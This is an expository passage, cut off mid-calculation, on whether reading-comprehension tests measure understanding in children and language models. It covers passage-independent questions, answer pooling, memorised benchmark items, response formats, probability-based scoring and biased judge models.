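A right answer about "dh" shows that the model knows a fact about decoding, but not that it can decode, since a text model can state a pronunciation rule without ever having pronounced anything. Many children can pronounce a word without being able to state the rule. Lelièvre and colleagues describe the benchmark as a test of whether models can retrieve facts, and are developing separate tests of whether models can use those facts. They also labelled each question as serving either decoding or language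 comprehension, following the simple view of reading. A larger set of questions labelled this way could give each model a separate score for each ability, but both scores would measure knowledge about reading rather than whether the model had understood a passage.

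## Removing the passage to see whether the questions need it

Comprehension questions measure understanding of a text only if people need the text to answer them. Suppose a child reads a passage about birds, and the tester then asks why some birds fly south in autumn. A child who already knows can answer correctly without understanding the passage. Researchers call a question passage-independent if people can answer it above chance without the text. To find such questions, a tester gives them to people who haven't seen the passage.

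### The Gray Oral Reading Test without its passages

American psychologists and teachers use the Gray Oral Reading Test to diagnose reading problems. A child reads short passages aloud while the examiner records the time and the errors, and the examiner then reads out questions about each passage. The test scores fluency and comprehension separately, so it seems well suited to finding children who read fluently but understand little. The questions in the third edition were multiple choice.

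In *Comprehending the Gray Oral Reading Test Without Reading It*, Keenan and Betjemann (2006) asked those questions to children and university students who had not seen the passages. Accuracy was above chance on 56 of the 65 questions, and above 75 per cent on about 16 of those.

Keenan and Betjemann also looked at people who took the test normally, with the passage. The best predictor of how well they did on a question was how easily people could answer it without the passage. Their accuracy in reading the passage aloud was a worse predictor. Some questions may be easy with or without the text, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the questions mainly measure what a reader got from the passage.

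The flaw affected diagnosis. Children with a reading disorder did as well as other children on the passage-independent questions and worse only on the questions that needed the passage. By the above-chance standard, only nine of the 65 questions needed it, so most of the test could not separate poor readers from good ones. Keenan, Betjemann and Olson (2008), in *Reading Comprehension Tests Vary in the Skills They Assess*, warn that a child who is poor at both decoding and comprehension could look like a good comprehender on this test. The flaw can also hide a specific comprehension deficit, because a fluent reader who understood little of the passages could earn a normal comprehension score from general knowledge. The examiner would then see no gap between fluency and comprehension.

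Keenan and colleagues found further signs of the problem when they gave several reading tests to 510 young people aged 8 to 18. In the Gray test, word decoding explained 7.5 per cent of the variation in scores beyond what listening comprehension explained. In two of the other tests, it explained 32 and 34 per cent. They argue that the Gray figure is low because the examiner reads the questions aloud and many of them can be answered without the passage, so a child can do well while decoding very little.

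Passage-independent questions also favour some readers over others. American testing bodies accept the Nelson–Denny Reading Test as evidence when students ask for extra time in examinations. Coleman and colleagues (2010) gave it without the passages to 253 typical college students, who got between 44 and 47 per cent right, where guessing among the five options would give 20 per cent. Without the passages, students with high scores for vocabulary and general knowledge answer about half of the questions correctly, and students with average or lower scores answer about a third. The test is therefore most likely to miss a comprehension problem in someone who knows a lot.

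Researchers have disagreed about how much this matters. In the early 1990s, Katz and colleagues found that many people could answer reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, without the passages, and that those who did well without them also tended to do well with them. They concluded that factors with little connection to the passage contribute substantially to the score. Freedle and Kostin disputed this in 1994, using questions from the SAT and other entrance examinations, and *The SAT Reading Task in Question* is a reply to them. The correlation doesn't settle the disagreement, because well-read people may both know more and read better. A more direct measure is how much harder the same questions become without the passage.

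The fifth edition of the Gray test, from 2012, has new questions and no answer options. Without options, a child can't answer by elimination and is unlikely to guess correctly, but a child who already knows why birds fly south can still answer that question without the passage. PAR, which sells the test, therefore goes too far in claiming on its *GORT-5* page that the open-ended format ensures that the questions depend on the passage. An earlier PAR page mentions studies of whether they do, which are better evidence than the format. Hall and Tannebaum (2013), in *Test Review*, worry that examiners may score free answers inconsistently, but the manual they review reports correlations of at least 0.99 between different examiners' scores, so the risk seems small for trained examiners.

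### Running the check on a language model

The check is easy to apply to a language model, and an evaluator can extend it by removing the question as well. Each test item then needs three runs:

| What the model receives | Where a score above chance can come from |
|---|---|
| Passage, question and options | The passage, general knowledge, cues in the options, or memory of the item |
| Question and options | General knowledge, cues in the options, or memory of the item |
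| Options alone | Cues in the options, a good guess at the missing question, or memory of the item |

If the test uses images or video, the evaluator removes those instead of the passage. A model may reply that it can't see any passage, and if the evaluator counts that reply as an error, the questions will appear to need the passage more than they do. The evaluator should tell the model to choose the most likely option anyway, and should report any refusals separately. Varying the order of the options also helps, since models tend to favour certain positions.

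Raw scores from the three runs are hard to compare because guessing inflates them all. The usual correction assumes that a reader knows the answer to some share of the questions, K, and guesses blindly on the rest. With *k* options, a blind guess is right 1/*k* of the time, so the observed accuracy *p* is

*p* = K + (1 − K) / *k*

Solving for K gives the corrected score:

K = (*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

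Suppose a model answers four-option questions with an accuracy of 0.90 with the passage and 0.55 without it. The corrected scores are

with the passage: (0.90 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.87

without the passage: (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40

Dividing 0.40 by 0.87 gives 0.46, so the model could earn 46 per cent of its above-chance credit without the text. Anyone looking only at the score of 0.90 would give the model's reading nearly twice as much credit as the test can support.

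That 46 per cent is the part of the score that gives no evidence of whether the model used the passage. It doesn't show that the model ignored the passage on those questions, because a model that could have answered from general knowledge may still have found the answer in the text.

The correction also assumes that a reader either knows the answer or has no idea, but people and models often have partial knowledge. A model that can always rule out two of the four options, and guesses between the other two, scores 0.50. The formula turns this into 0.33, as if the model knew a third of the answers, though it knew none of them for certain.

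One correct answer without the passage is weak evidence that a question doesn't need it, because guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. To find and remove the faulty questions, an evaluator should use several models or several runs. Whether a question needs the passage also depends on the reader. A question that no eight-year-old can answer without the passage may be trivial for a model that has learned from much of the web. So even if a test's publisher says the questions need the passage, an evaluator has to repeat the check with the model under test.

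### Benchmarks that models can answer without the text

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, applied the check to the benchmarks of their time. They trained some models on questions without passages and others on passages without questions, and both often did surprisingly well. Those models could learn a benchmark's patterns during training. Modern language models are usually tested without such training, but the problem remains. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave language models only the answer options. In 11 of 12 cases the models beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer.

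Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ran a larger check in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*. They gave three models 3,972 questions from QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long articles, but withheld the articles. They flagged a question if at least two of the three models answered it correctly. With four options, guessing alone would flag 15.6 per cent of the questions, but the models' answers flagged 49.7 per cent. All three models were right on 28.8 per cent, compared with the 1.6 per cent expected from independent guesses. Models can share a bias towards the same options, so these baselines are approximate, but the differences are far too large for that to matter much.

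The result was worse for RACE, a benchmark made from English reading examinations, where the same procedure flagged 64.4 per cent of the questions. On a sample of 380 RACE questions, the strongest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 0.963 with the passages and 0.674 without them. After correction for guessing, its score without the passages was 59 per cent of its score with them. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, scored 0.866 with the passages and 0.471 without them, which gives a corrected share of 36 per cent. Gemini scored higher partly because it could answer more of the questions without the passages.

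Removing the flagged questions helps, but a model may still beat guessing on the rest without the passage. Eltahir and colleagues kept only the QuALITY questions that at most one of their three screening models had answered correctly without the article. This selection means those three models would do badly on the remaining questions without the text, so the fair test is a model that took no part in the screening. Qwen3-8B, which took no part, scored 0.33, somewhat above the 0.25 expected from guessing.

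### Pooling the answer options

Even a question that needs the passage may not need much understanding of it. A model with a vague idea of the passage can often find the right option by rejecting the three wrong ones. Eltahir and colleagues designed a format called answer pooling to measure how much models gain this way.

Suppose an article about a polar voyage comes with two questions: why the captain turned back, and what delayed the second voyage. The correct answers are "the crew was ill" and "the harbour had frozen". In the ordinary format, the model chooses the captain's reason from four options written for that question. In the pooled format, the model answers both questions from one combined list and can't use any option twice. The frozen harbour becomes a plausible reason for turning back, and only a reader who knows which events belong to which voyage can reject it.

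Eltahir and colleagues pooled the answer options from five QuALITY questions at a time, for 20 in total. This lowers the chance of guessing all five answers from about one in a thousand to about one in 1.9 million. The method needs no new questions, and a model that recognises each right answer should lose no accuracy. Eltahir and colleagues call the difference between a model's ordinary accuracy and its pooled accuracy the elimination credit.

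In a second test with the pool, they deleted two of the right answers from each group of five questions and told the models to write "none" for any question whose answer was missing from the list. A reader who understood the article should notice that nothing on the list fits those two questions. The last column of the table shows how often a model chose an answer anyway.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Pooled accuracy | Elimination credit | Answered when the right answer was missing |
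|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.955 | 0.923 | 0.032 | 0.167 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.916 | 0.873 | 0.043 | 0.278 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.877 | 0.787 | 0.090 | 0.698 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.766 | 0.562 | 0.204 | 0.877 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.731 | 0.583 | 0.148 | 0.970 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.704 | 0.467 | 0.237 | 0.945 |

The weaker models lost far more than the stronger ones, so the ordinary format had made the models look more alike than they were. The gap between the best and worst models grew from 0.25 to 0.46, and gpt-oss-120b, which was ahead of Gemma 3 12B in the ordinary format, fell behind it in the pooled one.

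A long list of options might be harder for reasons unrelated to understanding. To test this, Eltahir and colleagues kept the list at 20 options but replaced the wrong ones with correct answers to questions about other articles. Every text model then did at least as well as in the ordinary format, so models can evidently handle a list of that length. But the substitutes were easy to reject, which could have hidden a small drop in performance caused by the longer list.

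Some of the answers counted as errors may have been acceptable, because in 7.5 per cent of the questions at least two of three screening models found another option in the pool that also answered the question. Ambiguous options or chance could fully explain Gemini 3.8 Flash's loss of about 3 points, but neither could plausibly explain a loss of 20 points or more. All the models had to answer with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so their scores are lower than they could reach in normal use.

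Models with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in how often they answer a question that has no right option. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.750 and 0.753 on the questions that still had an answer, but Flash-Lite was two and a half times as likely to answer a question that had none. This gap is weak evidence that Flash-Lite understood less, because its rate of answering such questions fell from 0.698 to 0.242 when the researchers went back to separate questions and printed "none of these" as an option. Every other model's rate fell too. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from a tendency to choose from the list even when every option is wrong, which some pupils share. With the printed option, ten of the eleven models also rejected more questions that did have an answer.

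Pooling doesn't make a question depend on its passage. When Eltahir and colleagues removed the RACE passages, the models lost an average of 43 per cent of their accuracy in the ordinary format and 37 per cent in the pooled format. Before pooling the options, an evaluator has to screen out questions that can be answered without the passage.

### Removing the image

Tests of models that take images have the same weakness. MMMU-Pro is a benchmark of university-level questions about diagrams, charts and pictures, with ten options each. Its makers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer, but Eltahir and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B still scored 0.330 without the images, compared with 0.513 with them. Guessing would give 0.10. After correction for guessing, the model kept 56 per cent of its score when the images were removed. The screening used earlier models, and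 newer ones can probably answer questions that those could not.

Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report in *Seeing is Believing* that models can correctly answer more than 15 per cent of the items in existing benchmarks of questions about surprising pictures without the image. This is unexpected because the right answers should be hard to guess. In one of the paper's examples, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. Most of the leading models they tried replied 114 when shown the picture and asked what the boy wrote, and a model without the image should have no reason to say 110.

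They give three explanations. The model may have no strong expectation and guess correctly. The question may reveal that something is surprising, as in "what is unusual in this image?" Or the model may expect what the test writers thought surprising. Because of this last possibility, test writers can't assume that a model's expectations match their own. When Ma and colleagues compared six models, the models' expectations agreed with one another less than 80 per cent of the time.

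Ma and colleagues therefore run each model twice on their own benchmark of 4,500 questions, first without the images and then with them. They drop the questions the model got right without the image and count how often it repeats its wrong answers to the others once it has the image. GPT-5.5 did so on 26 per cent of these remaining questions, and the smallest model they tested did so on 72 per cent. This comparison is more informative than two average scores because it shows whether the image changed each answer. Evaluators could do the same with passages that contradict common expectations.

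It is easier to run these checks while writing a test than to repair the test later. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes running them on a benchmark of 2,366 questions about images connected with Polish language and culture. The team gave models the questions without the images, and rewrote or removed those that the models could still answer. They also gave 11 models the images and the answer options without the questions. If the models chose correctly more than about 60 per cent of the time, the team reviewed the item and, where necessary, wrote more plausible wrong options, added options or removed the options altogether. More than a third of the benchmark's items are yes-or-no questions, for which a single correct answer without the image means little because guessing succeeds half the time.

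### Guessing from cues or working out the question

A model that picks the right option without seeing the question has not necessarily found a flaw in the test. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the soda can because it is the only drink, a superficial cue unrelated to the subject. Or it could notice that the other three are hard to dispose of, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the soda can because people can recycle it. In that case, the model would be using the knowledge that the test was meant to measure.

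BenchMarker is designed to separate these two cases automatically. Three models receive only the options, reason step by step, choose an answer and then guess what the question was. Another model compares the guess with the real question. The tool reports a shortcut only if the models choose the right option and the guessed question doesn't match the real one. Balepur and colleagues checked the comparison against human judgements of 271 items, and the best model agreed with the annotators on 82 per cent. Always answering "no shortcut" would have agreed on 64 per cent.

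The human annotators judged only whether two questions matched, and couldn't see how the model had chosen its answer. A model might pick the soda can because it's the only drink and then, when asked for the question, come up with a sensible one about recycling. BenchMarker would count that as legitimate inference. It can also miss legitimate inference, if a model reasons well about the options but settles on a slightly different question.

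The distinction is a weaker defense of a reading test than of a general knowledge test. Working out a missing question takes ability, and a model that infers a question about recycling and answers it has shown that it knows something about recycling, which is what a science test measures. But if the question was meant to test whether the model understood a particular article, the same answer is no evidence that it did.

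One question about a passage can also help answer another. A reader who has never seen the article can learn from "Why did the captain turn back?" that the captain turned back, and may use this to answer the next question. Combining such clues into a likely story resembles what good readers do with a text. A tester who wants to know whether the reader understood the article should still present the questions without the passage, first one at a time and then all together, to see how much they help answer one another.

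The remedy depends on the cause. If the options contain cues, test writers can write better wrong options, or they can remove the options and compare the model's own answer with a reference, which is called answer matching. If the model answers from general knowledge, better options won't help, and the writers need questions about things the model can't have known, such as invented facts. Repairs can also create new faults. In MMLU-Pro, a revision of a popular knowledge benchmark, a language model wrote additional wrong options. The revision lowered models' scores, but Balepur and colleagues found that some of the new options were implausible and others were correct answers.

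### Memorised test items

A model may also answer without the passage because it saw the item during training. People who test children reduce this risk by keeping the test out of circulation and using a second version for retests. The Gray test, for instance, has two forms with different passages. Benchmarks for language models are usually public, and copies spread across the web, where developers collect training text.

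The three runs can't distinguish memory from the other causes, since a model that has memorised an item may recognise it from the question or even from the options alone. In BenchMarker's test for shortcuts, a model that remembers the item can reproduce the missing question almost exactly, and the tool would count this as successful inference. Pooling doesn't help either, because a model that remembers the right answer can find it among 20 options just as it can among four.

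Memorisation therefore needs a separate check. BenchMarker searches the web for each question together with its answer, then uses a language model to check whether any result contains the item in the same or nearly the same words. A page that only states the relevant fact doesn't count, because learning a fact is different from memorising a test item. By this method, 47 per cent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, are online.

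Balepur and colleagues compared the search tool with people who had looked for 229 items by hand on four search engines. When the tool reported a copy, it was right 86 per cent of the time, but its overall results imply that it found only a little over half of the items that the people found. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that an item isn't online. Even when an item is online, a particular model may not have trained on it or remember it. Balepur and colleagues found that models tend to score higher on the items that are online, which could be because they memorised some of them or because those items are easier for other reasons.

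A stronger check compares a model's scores on old items with its scores on new ones of the same kind and difficulty, written after its training ended. If the model does much better on the old items, memory is a likely explanation. Test writers can also use material that has never been public. Kołos and colleagues took nearly 30 per cent of the images in their Polish benchmark from the annotators' private collections. That protection weakens once the benchmark is public, so they published only 406 questions as examples of the different types and reserved the other 1,960 for the final evaluation.

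## Choosing how the reader must answer

Even when nobody can answer the questions without the passage, a comprehension score depends on how the reader must answer. A child may understand a story but retell it badly, or half understand it yet recognise the right answer in a list. Every response format requires some abilities besides comprehension, and these differ between people and language models.

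### Five response formats

Keenan and colleagues compared five formats by giving the same 510 young people four reading tests, one of which scores comprehension in two ways.

| Format | Test | What the reader does | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze | Woodcock–Johnson Passage Comprehension | Silently reads one to three sentences and supplies a missing word | The right word |
| Picture choice | Peabody Individual Achievement Test | Silently reads a sentence, then picks one of four pictures | The picture that matches the sentence |
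| Multiple choice | Gray Oral Reading Test | Reads 80 to 150 words aloud, then chooses an answer to each question | The right option |
| Short answer | Qualitative Reading Inventory | Reads 250 to 785 words aloud, then answers questions in their own words | An answer the examiner accepts |
| Retelling | Qualitative Reading Inventory | Retells the same passage | Each idea that is on a checklist |

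If all five comprehension scores measured one ability, a child who did well on one would usually do well on the others. Two tests of reading single words, for example, correlated at 0.88. The comprehension scores correlated much less, from 0.31 between the Gray test and retelling to 0.70 between cloze and picture choice. Retelling and short answers correlated at only 0.41, even though both were about the same passage.

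Chance errors also lower correlations, so Keenan and colleagues looked more directly at what each test measured. They calculated how much of the variation in scores listening comprehension could explain beyond what decoding already explained. In the picture test, decoding alone explained 54.0 per cent, and the two together explained 58.7 per cent. Listening comprehension therefore added

58.7 − 54.0 = 4.7

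or about 5 per cent. It added 7 per cent in the cloze test, 14 per cent in retelling and 17 per cent in short answers. The listening measure itself included a spoken cloze task, so the low figure for written cloze is not just a result of comparing different formats.

Sample items show why the cloze and picture tests depend so much on decoding. Keenan and colleagues could not print real test items, so they wrote similar ones. In the picture item, a child reads that some patients were amazed by a giraffe. The wrong pictures show parents instead of patients, or graffiti instead of a giraffe, so a child who misreads one of those words is likely to choose a wrong picture. In the cloze item, the speaker thought a painting was too enormous but did not feel like arguing about the ____. The answer is "size", but a child who can't read "enormous" will probably say "painting". That answer earns no credit,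 even though it is sensible and shows that the child has connected the two sentences.

Nation and Snowling had found a similar pattern in 1997 among 184 children aged seven to ten. Scores for completing sentences depended mostly on word recognition, while comprehension of longer texts depended more on listening comprehension. Keenan and colleagues suspect that passage length matters more than format. A long story about a magician will mention a rabbit and a hat, which help a child work out the word "magician", but a single sentence may offer no such help. Their data can't confirm this, because no format appeared with both short and long passages.

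The same test can also measure different abilities in different children. Among weaker word readers, decoding explained 48 per cent of the variation in picture-choice scores beyond what listening comprehension explained, compared with 12 per cent among stronger readers. With a text model, the item about the painting would test only whether the model connects "enormous" with size. The item would therefore be a purer test of comprehension for the model than for the child, but also much easier.

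### Tests that disagree about the same child

These differences affect which children get help. Keenan and colleagues cite a study in which at least one of three reading tests identified a comprehension deficit in 43.5 per cent of the children, but all three did so in only 9.4 per cent. Nearly four in five of the children with a deficit on at least one test therefore passed at least one of the others. *Reading comprehension tests and poor readers* (2014) likewise found that a cloze test, in which children choose the missing word from a few options, and a recall test identified different groups of poor readers.

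Similar formats reduce the disagreement but don't remove it. Colenbrander, Nickels and Kohnen (2017), in *Similar but different*, gave 95 Australian children the Neale Analysis of Reading Ability and the York Assessment of Reading for Comprehension. Both tests use open questions about passages read aloud. Depending on the criteria, they classified between 15 and 34 per cent of the children differently.

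One likely reason is that the Neale test ends when a child makes too many reading errors, usually 16 in a passage, so poor decoders answer fewer questions and can't score highly for comprehension. The York test bases every child's comprehension score on the same number of questions. As one would expect, the Neale test classified more children as poor at both decoding and comprehension than the York test, which classified more as poor decoders with adequate comprehension.

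Agreement was highest, at 85 per cent, when Colenbrander and colleagues counted only very low scores as a deficit. But under such a strict cut-off, most children have no deficit on either test, and each of them counts as a case of agreement. Overall agreement can therefore be high even when the two tests give different results for many of the few children who have a deficit on at least one.

Tests for adults disagree too. *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* covers 91 students and staff at a British university who took the comprehension parts of the Nelson–Denny Reading Test and the Wechsler Individual Achievement Test. The scores correlated at 0.22. The tests had reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.62 in this group, and one can estimate what the correlation would be without chance errors by dividing it by the square root of the product of the reliabilities:

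0.22 / √(0.75 × 0.62) = 0.32

The corrected figure is still low for two tests that supposedly measure the same ability. This may be partly because university students differ less in comprehension than the general population, which lowers correlations.

The researchers also tracked the participants' eyes while they read 40 paragraphs. Some paragraphs came with an easy question about the topic, and others with a harder one about the main idea. People with high Nelson–Denny scores sped up more over the session and adjusted their reading differently for the two kinds of question, while Wechsler scores predicted none of this. The researchers concluded that the Nelson–Denny test better predicts how skilled adults respond to the demands of a task.

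That conclusion depends on the outcome measured. The Nelson–Denny test had a strict time limit and used only non-fiction, like the paragraphs in the experiment, so it may have predicted reading speed partly because it resembled the task. The Wechsler test correlated more strongly with accuracy on the experiment's questions, at 0.22 against 0.11 for the Nelson–Denny. Neither test predicted accuracy well, and the results give little reason to treat either as the true measure of comprehension.

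### What a cloze score shows about a model

Cloze is the human test that most resembles how developers train language models. Pretraining consists almost entirely of filling in missing words, which children rarely practise. A model's high average score on ordinary cloze items therefore mainly shows that training worked. To learn more, an evaluator needs items whose answers depend on something the neighbouring words don't suggest.

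In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) tested BERT, an early language model trained to fill in hidden words, on such items from psychologists' experiments. In the first sentence of one item, a man complains that he can't get the red colour off his face after a kiss. In the second, he asks the woman to stop wearing something. People say "lipstick", which they have to infer from the first sentence. The larger of two BERT versions ranked the expected word first in 35 per cent of 34 such items.

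Ettinger then altered the context to see what information BERT had used. Shuffling the words of the first sentence reduced its accuracy to 17 per cent, and cutting most of the second sentence reduced it to 18 per cent, so BERT had used both word order and distant information. But BERT still answered some items correctly because they contained a revealing word, such as "touchdown", which suggests football in any word order.

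The best-known result concerns negation. BERT correctly gave "bird" a higher probability than "tree" after "A robin is a", but it also did so after "A robin is not a", where "tree" would make the sentence true. It made the same mistake on all the other simple negated sentences, though it always preferred the true category in the affirmative ones.

A word's probability reflects what people are likely to write, and few people have reason to write that a robin is not a tree. BERT's preference for "bird" after "A robin is not a" therefore may not show a failure to understand "not". People's brains show a similar pattern in the N400, an electrical response about 400 milliseconds after a word that tends to be larger when the word is unexpected. After "not a", it is smaller for "bird" than for "tree". On natural negated sentences, such as ones about how hard it is to give up smoking, the larger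 BERT model gave the true ending a higher probability every time. There were only a few of these sentences, and Ettinger suspects that BERT did well because similar ones are common in its training text.

Current chatbots can easily answer whether a robin is a tree, so the finding no longer describes the state of the art. But a wrong word in a cloze test is still hard to interpret. The model may have misunderstood the sentence, or it may have correctly predicted what people usually write. Asking the model a direct question avoids that confusion.

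### Letting the model write its own answer

Multiple choice is easy to score, but it only requires the reader to recognise an answer. A model can also gain credit by ruling out wrong options, as the pooled lists of options showed. Answer matching avoids both problems, because the model writes its own answer and a second model compares it with a reference answer.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested this first on difficult mathematics problems, because a program can check written answers to those by fixed rules. They compared several scoring methods with the program's verdicts on one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Their measure of agreement was Scott's π:

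π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Scoring method | π |
|---|---|
| Choosing the option with the highest probability as a continuation of the question | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Asking about each option separately, whether it is correct | 0.43 |
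| A large model judging the written answer without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| A small model matching the written answer to a reference answer | 0.97 |
| The same large model matching the written answer to a reference answer | 0.98 |

Ordinary multiple choice mostly erred by overstating the model's ability. In 85 per cent of the disagreements, the model chose the right option but could not produce the right answer unaided. Asking about each option separately gave an overall accuracy of about 50 per cent, close to the 52 per cent from answer matching, but the two methods often gave different results on individual questions. A method can therefore produce a plausible average while scoring many individual answers wrongly.

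Chandak and colleagues also had people grade written answers to questions from two benchmarks of academic knowledge. Recent models that compared each answer with a reference answer agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another. The graders also used the reference, so this test favours matching over a judge that has no reference. The mathematics results don't have that weakness. The choice of method also changed how models ranked, so it matters even to someone who only wants to know which model is best.

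Answer matching needs questions that have a single right answer even without the options. Chandak and colleagues removed more than half of their questions because they didn't meet this requirement. Many reading tests would lose items too, since a question like "Which title suits the passage best?" has no definite answer until the reader sees the options. A model might also get credit for a vague answer or for giving several answers at once, a possibility that Chandak and colleagues didn't test.

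Matching also has to work for the kind of writing the evaluator wants to score. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of many studies of automatic scoring, found that human graders' agreement on a question did not predict how well models would score the answers. People disagree when a question or its marking guide is ambiguous. Models may fail for other reasons, such as children's spelling, so they may score answers badly even when human graders agree.

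### Scores taken from probabilities

Evaluators often take the probabilities a model gives to the permitted answers at the point where its reply would begin, and rescale them to add up to 1, without letting the model write anything. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.0003 and "B" a probability of 0.0001, and almost all the rest goes to "The". After rescaling, "A" has a probability of 0.75, which looks like a clear preference even though the model was about to write a sentence that might have ended by choosing B.

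*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the model was answering a different question from the one being scored. The prompt contained a reading question with options A to D and the instruction to answer with a letter. It then asked how many of 100 readers who had seen only a short note about the passage would answer that question correctly, and permitted the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The scoring program used only the probabilities of those five numbers.

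In 118 of 120 such prompts, the most probable next token for the model Qwen3-4B was a letter, so it was about to answer the reading question before making the forecast. In one example, the five numbers had a combined probability of about five in a trillion, but rescaling their probabilities still produced a normal-looking forecast.

Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at telling questions the reader answered correctly from those it answered wrongly. When one question of each kind was paired, the forecast was higher for the correctly answered one 49 per cent of the time. Guo and colleagues then began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", so that a number had to come next, and the figure rose to 62 per cent. The forecasts still had slightly larger squared errors than a constant forecast of 50 per cent. The change made the program score the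 right question, but the models were poor at answering it.

To catch this kind of error, an evaluator can add up the probabilities of the permitted answers before rescaling them. If the total is below one half, the model will probably write something else, and the evaluator should read what it writes instead. The permitted answers must also begin with different tokens. For one model, all five numbers began with the same token in the original prompt, so a score based on the first token was the same for all five. These checks require the model's probabilities. If a company doesn't provide them, the evaluator has to score what the model writes.

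### Are the same questions hard for people and for models?

If a test measures the same ability in people and in models, both should find roughly the same questions difficult. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) compared 18 models with human test-takers on 1,053 multiple-choice questions, most about reading and the rest about American history and economics. For each question, they compared the share of people who answered correctly with the probability that a model gave to the right option.

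Human difficulty and the models' probabilities matched best on reading questions for intermediate learners of English, where the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. Differences in human difficulty therefore accounted for between 10 and 31 per cent of the variation in a model's probabilities (the squares of those correlations). Most other sets gave weaker results. On some history questions for fourth-graders, certain models were more confident when the question was harder for children. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and they were bad at predicting which wrong options would tempt people.

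A weak correlation means that an evaluator can't use human difficulty to interpret a model's score. A child who answers the hardest questions on a test can almost certainly answer the easy ones, but a model may still miss them, so its total score could hide failures on questions that nearly every child gets right. The weak correlation doesn't show that models fail to understand the passages, because people may miss a question when they don't know a rare word or have lost concentration, and neither is likely to affect a model.

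Evaluators also can't rely on a model to predict which questions people will find hard, so they still have to test the questions on people. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) examined this with questions from a large reading and writing examination. All the language models had trouble identifying the hard questions, and GPT 5.4, the more advanced model, tended to underestimate difficulty.

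### Scoring a retelling

Retelling gives the reader the least help, because it has no options to recognise and no questions that hint at what was important. It also demands the most expressive skill, so a child who understood the story but speaks hesitantly may score too low, and a language model may score too high because its output is fluent.

Scoring by hand is slow, but models can now do much of the work. *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives* (2023) divided each story into numbered clauses and had GPT-4 identify which of them appeared in a person's retelling. GPT-4 usually recognised when one phrase expressed several clauses. The study used a fixed version of GPT-4 because OpenAI's updates could change the results.

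An evaluator could score a model's retelling in the same way, but should also count errors. For example, a model might be given this passage: "Mara lent her brother her car because his had broken down. He returned it with an empty tank, so she missed her train." It might retell it as "Mara's brother borrowed her car and brought it back with no fuel, so she missed her flight. She was furious."

| Proposition | In the retelling |
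|---|---|
| Mara lent her brother her car | Recalled |
| His car had broken down | Left out |
| That was why she lent him hers | Left out |
| He returned it with an empty tank | Recalled |
| She missed her train | Distorted: a flight |
| The empty tank was the reason | Recalled |
| She was furious | Added |

The retelling contains three of the passage's six propositions, so its recall is 50 per cent. Three of its five statements are correct, so its accuracy is 60 per cent. The evaluator should report both figures, because a model can raise its recall by writing more and its accuracy by writing less. Setting the length in advance makes retellings easier to compare.

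When an answer adds something to the passage, the evaluator should also decide whether it is an inference the passage supports or an invention. Mara's anger isn't in the passage, but many people would infer it, and a reader with a good situation model makes such inferences.

A checklist may also suit short texts better than long ones. *Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments* (2025) argues that people remember long stories by their themes and main events, which a list of details may not capture. The researchers scored retellings of stories of about 1,500 words using text embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. This method rewards a reader who has grasped the main events, but it could easily miss a distortion, since sentences about missing a train and missing a flight have very similar embeddings.

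A child usually retells a story from memory, while a model still has the passage in its input and can copy it. One solution is to have the model write a short note, then restart it with only the note and ask for the retelling. In part of their study, Guo and colleagues similarly had a model write a note of at most 32 words and then answer a question from the note alone. This method makes the model decide what matters, but the score then also depends on how well it compresses text.

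The greatest risk in automatic scoring is that the judge rewards good writing. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judge models on pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with formatting. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the judges preferred the formatted version 73 to 97 per cent of the time, while two human annotators preferred it 57 per cent of the time on average. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) summarises evidence that judges also favour longer answers and a confident tone, even when the content is wrong. Chandak and colleagues found that when leading models judged without a reference answer, more than 80 per cent of their mistakes came from accepting wrong answers.

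A judge with these habits would overrate models that write fluently without understanding. The evaluator can reduce the risk by asking the judge about one proposition at a time and requiring it to quote the words that express that proposition. The evaluator can also test the judge on retellings with known errors. If the judge scores a polished retelling that wrongly says Mara missed her flight above a clumsy but correct one, its other scores can't be trusted.

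### Combining tests

Since every format has its own weaknesses, testers often advise using several. Suppose that 8 per cent of children are poor comprehenders. A test has a sensitivity of 0.70, meaning that it identifies 70 per cent of them, and a specificity of 0.95, meaning that it correctly clears 95 per cent of the other children. Among 1,000 children, the test gives these positive results:

poor comprehenders: 80 × 0.70 = 56

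other children: 920 × 0.05 = 46

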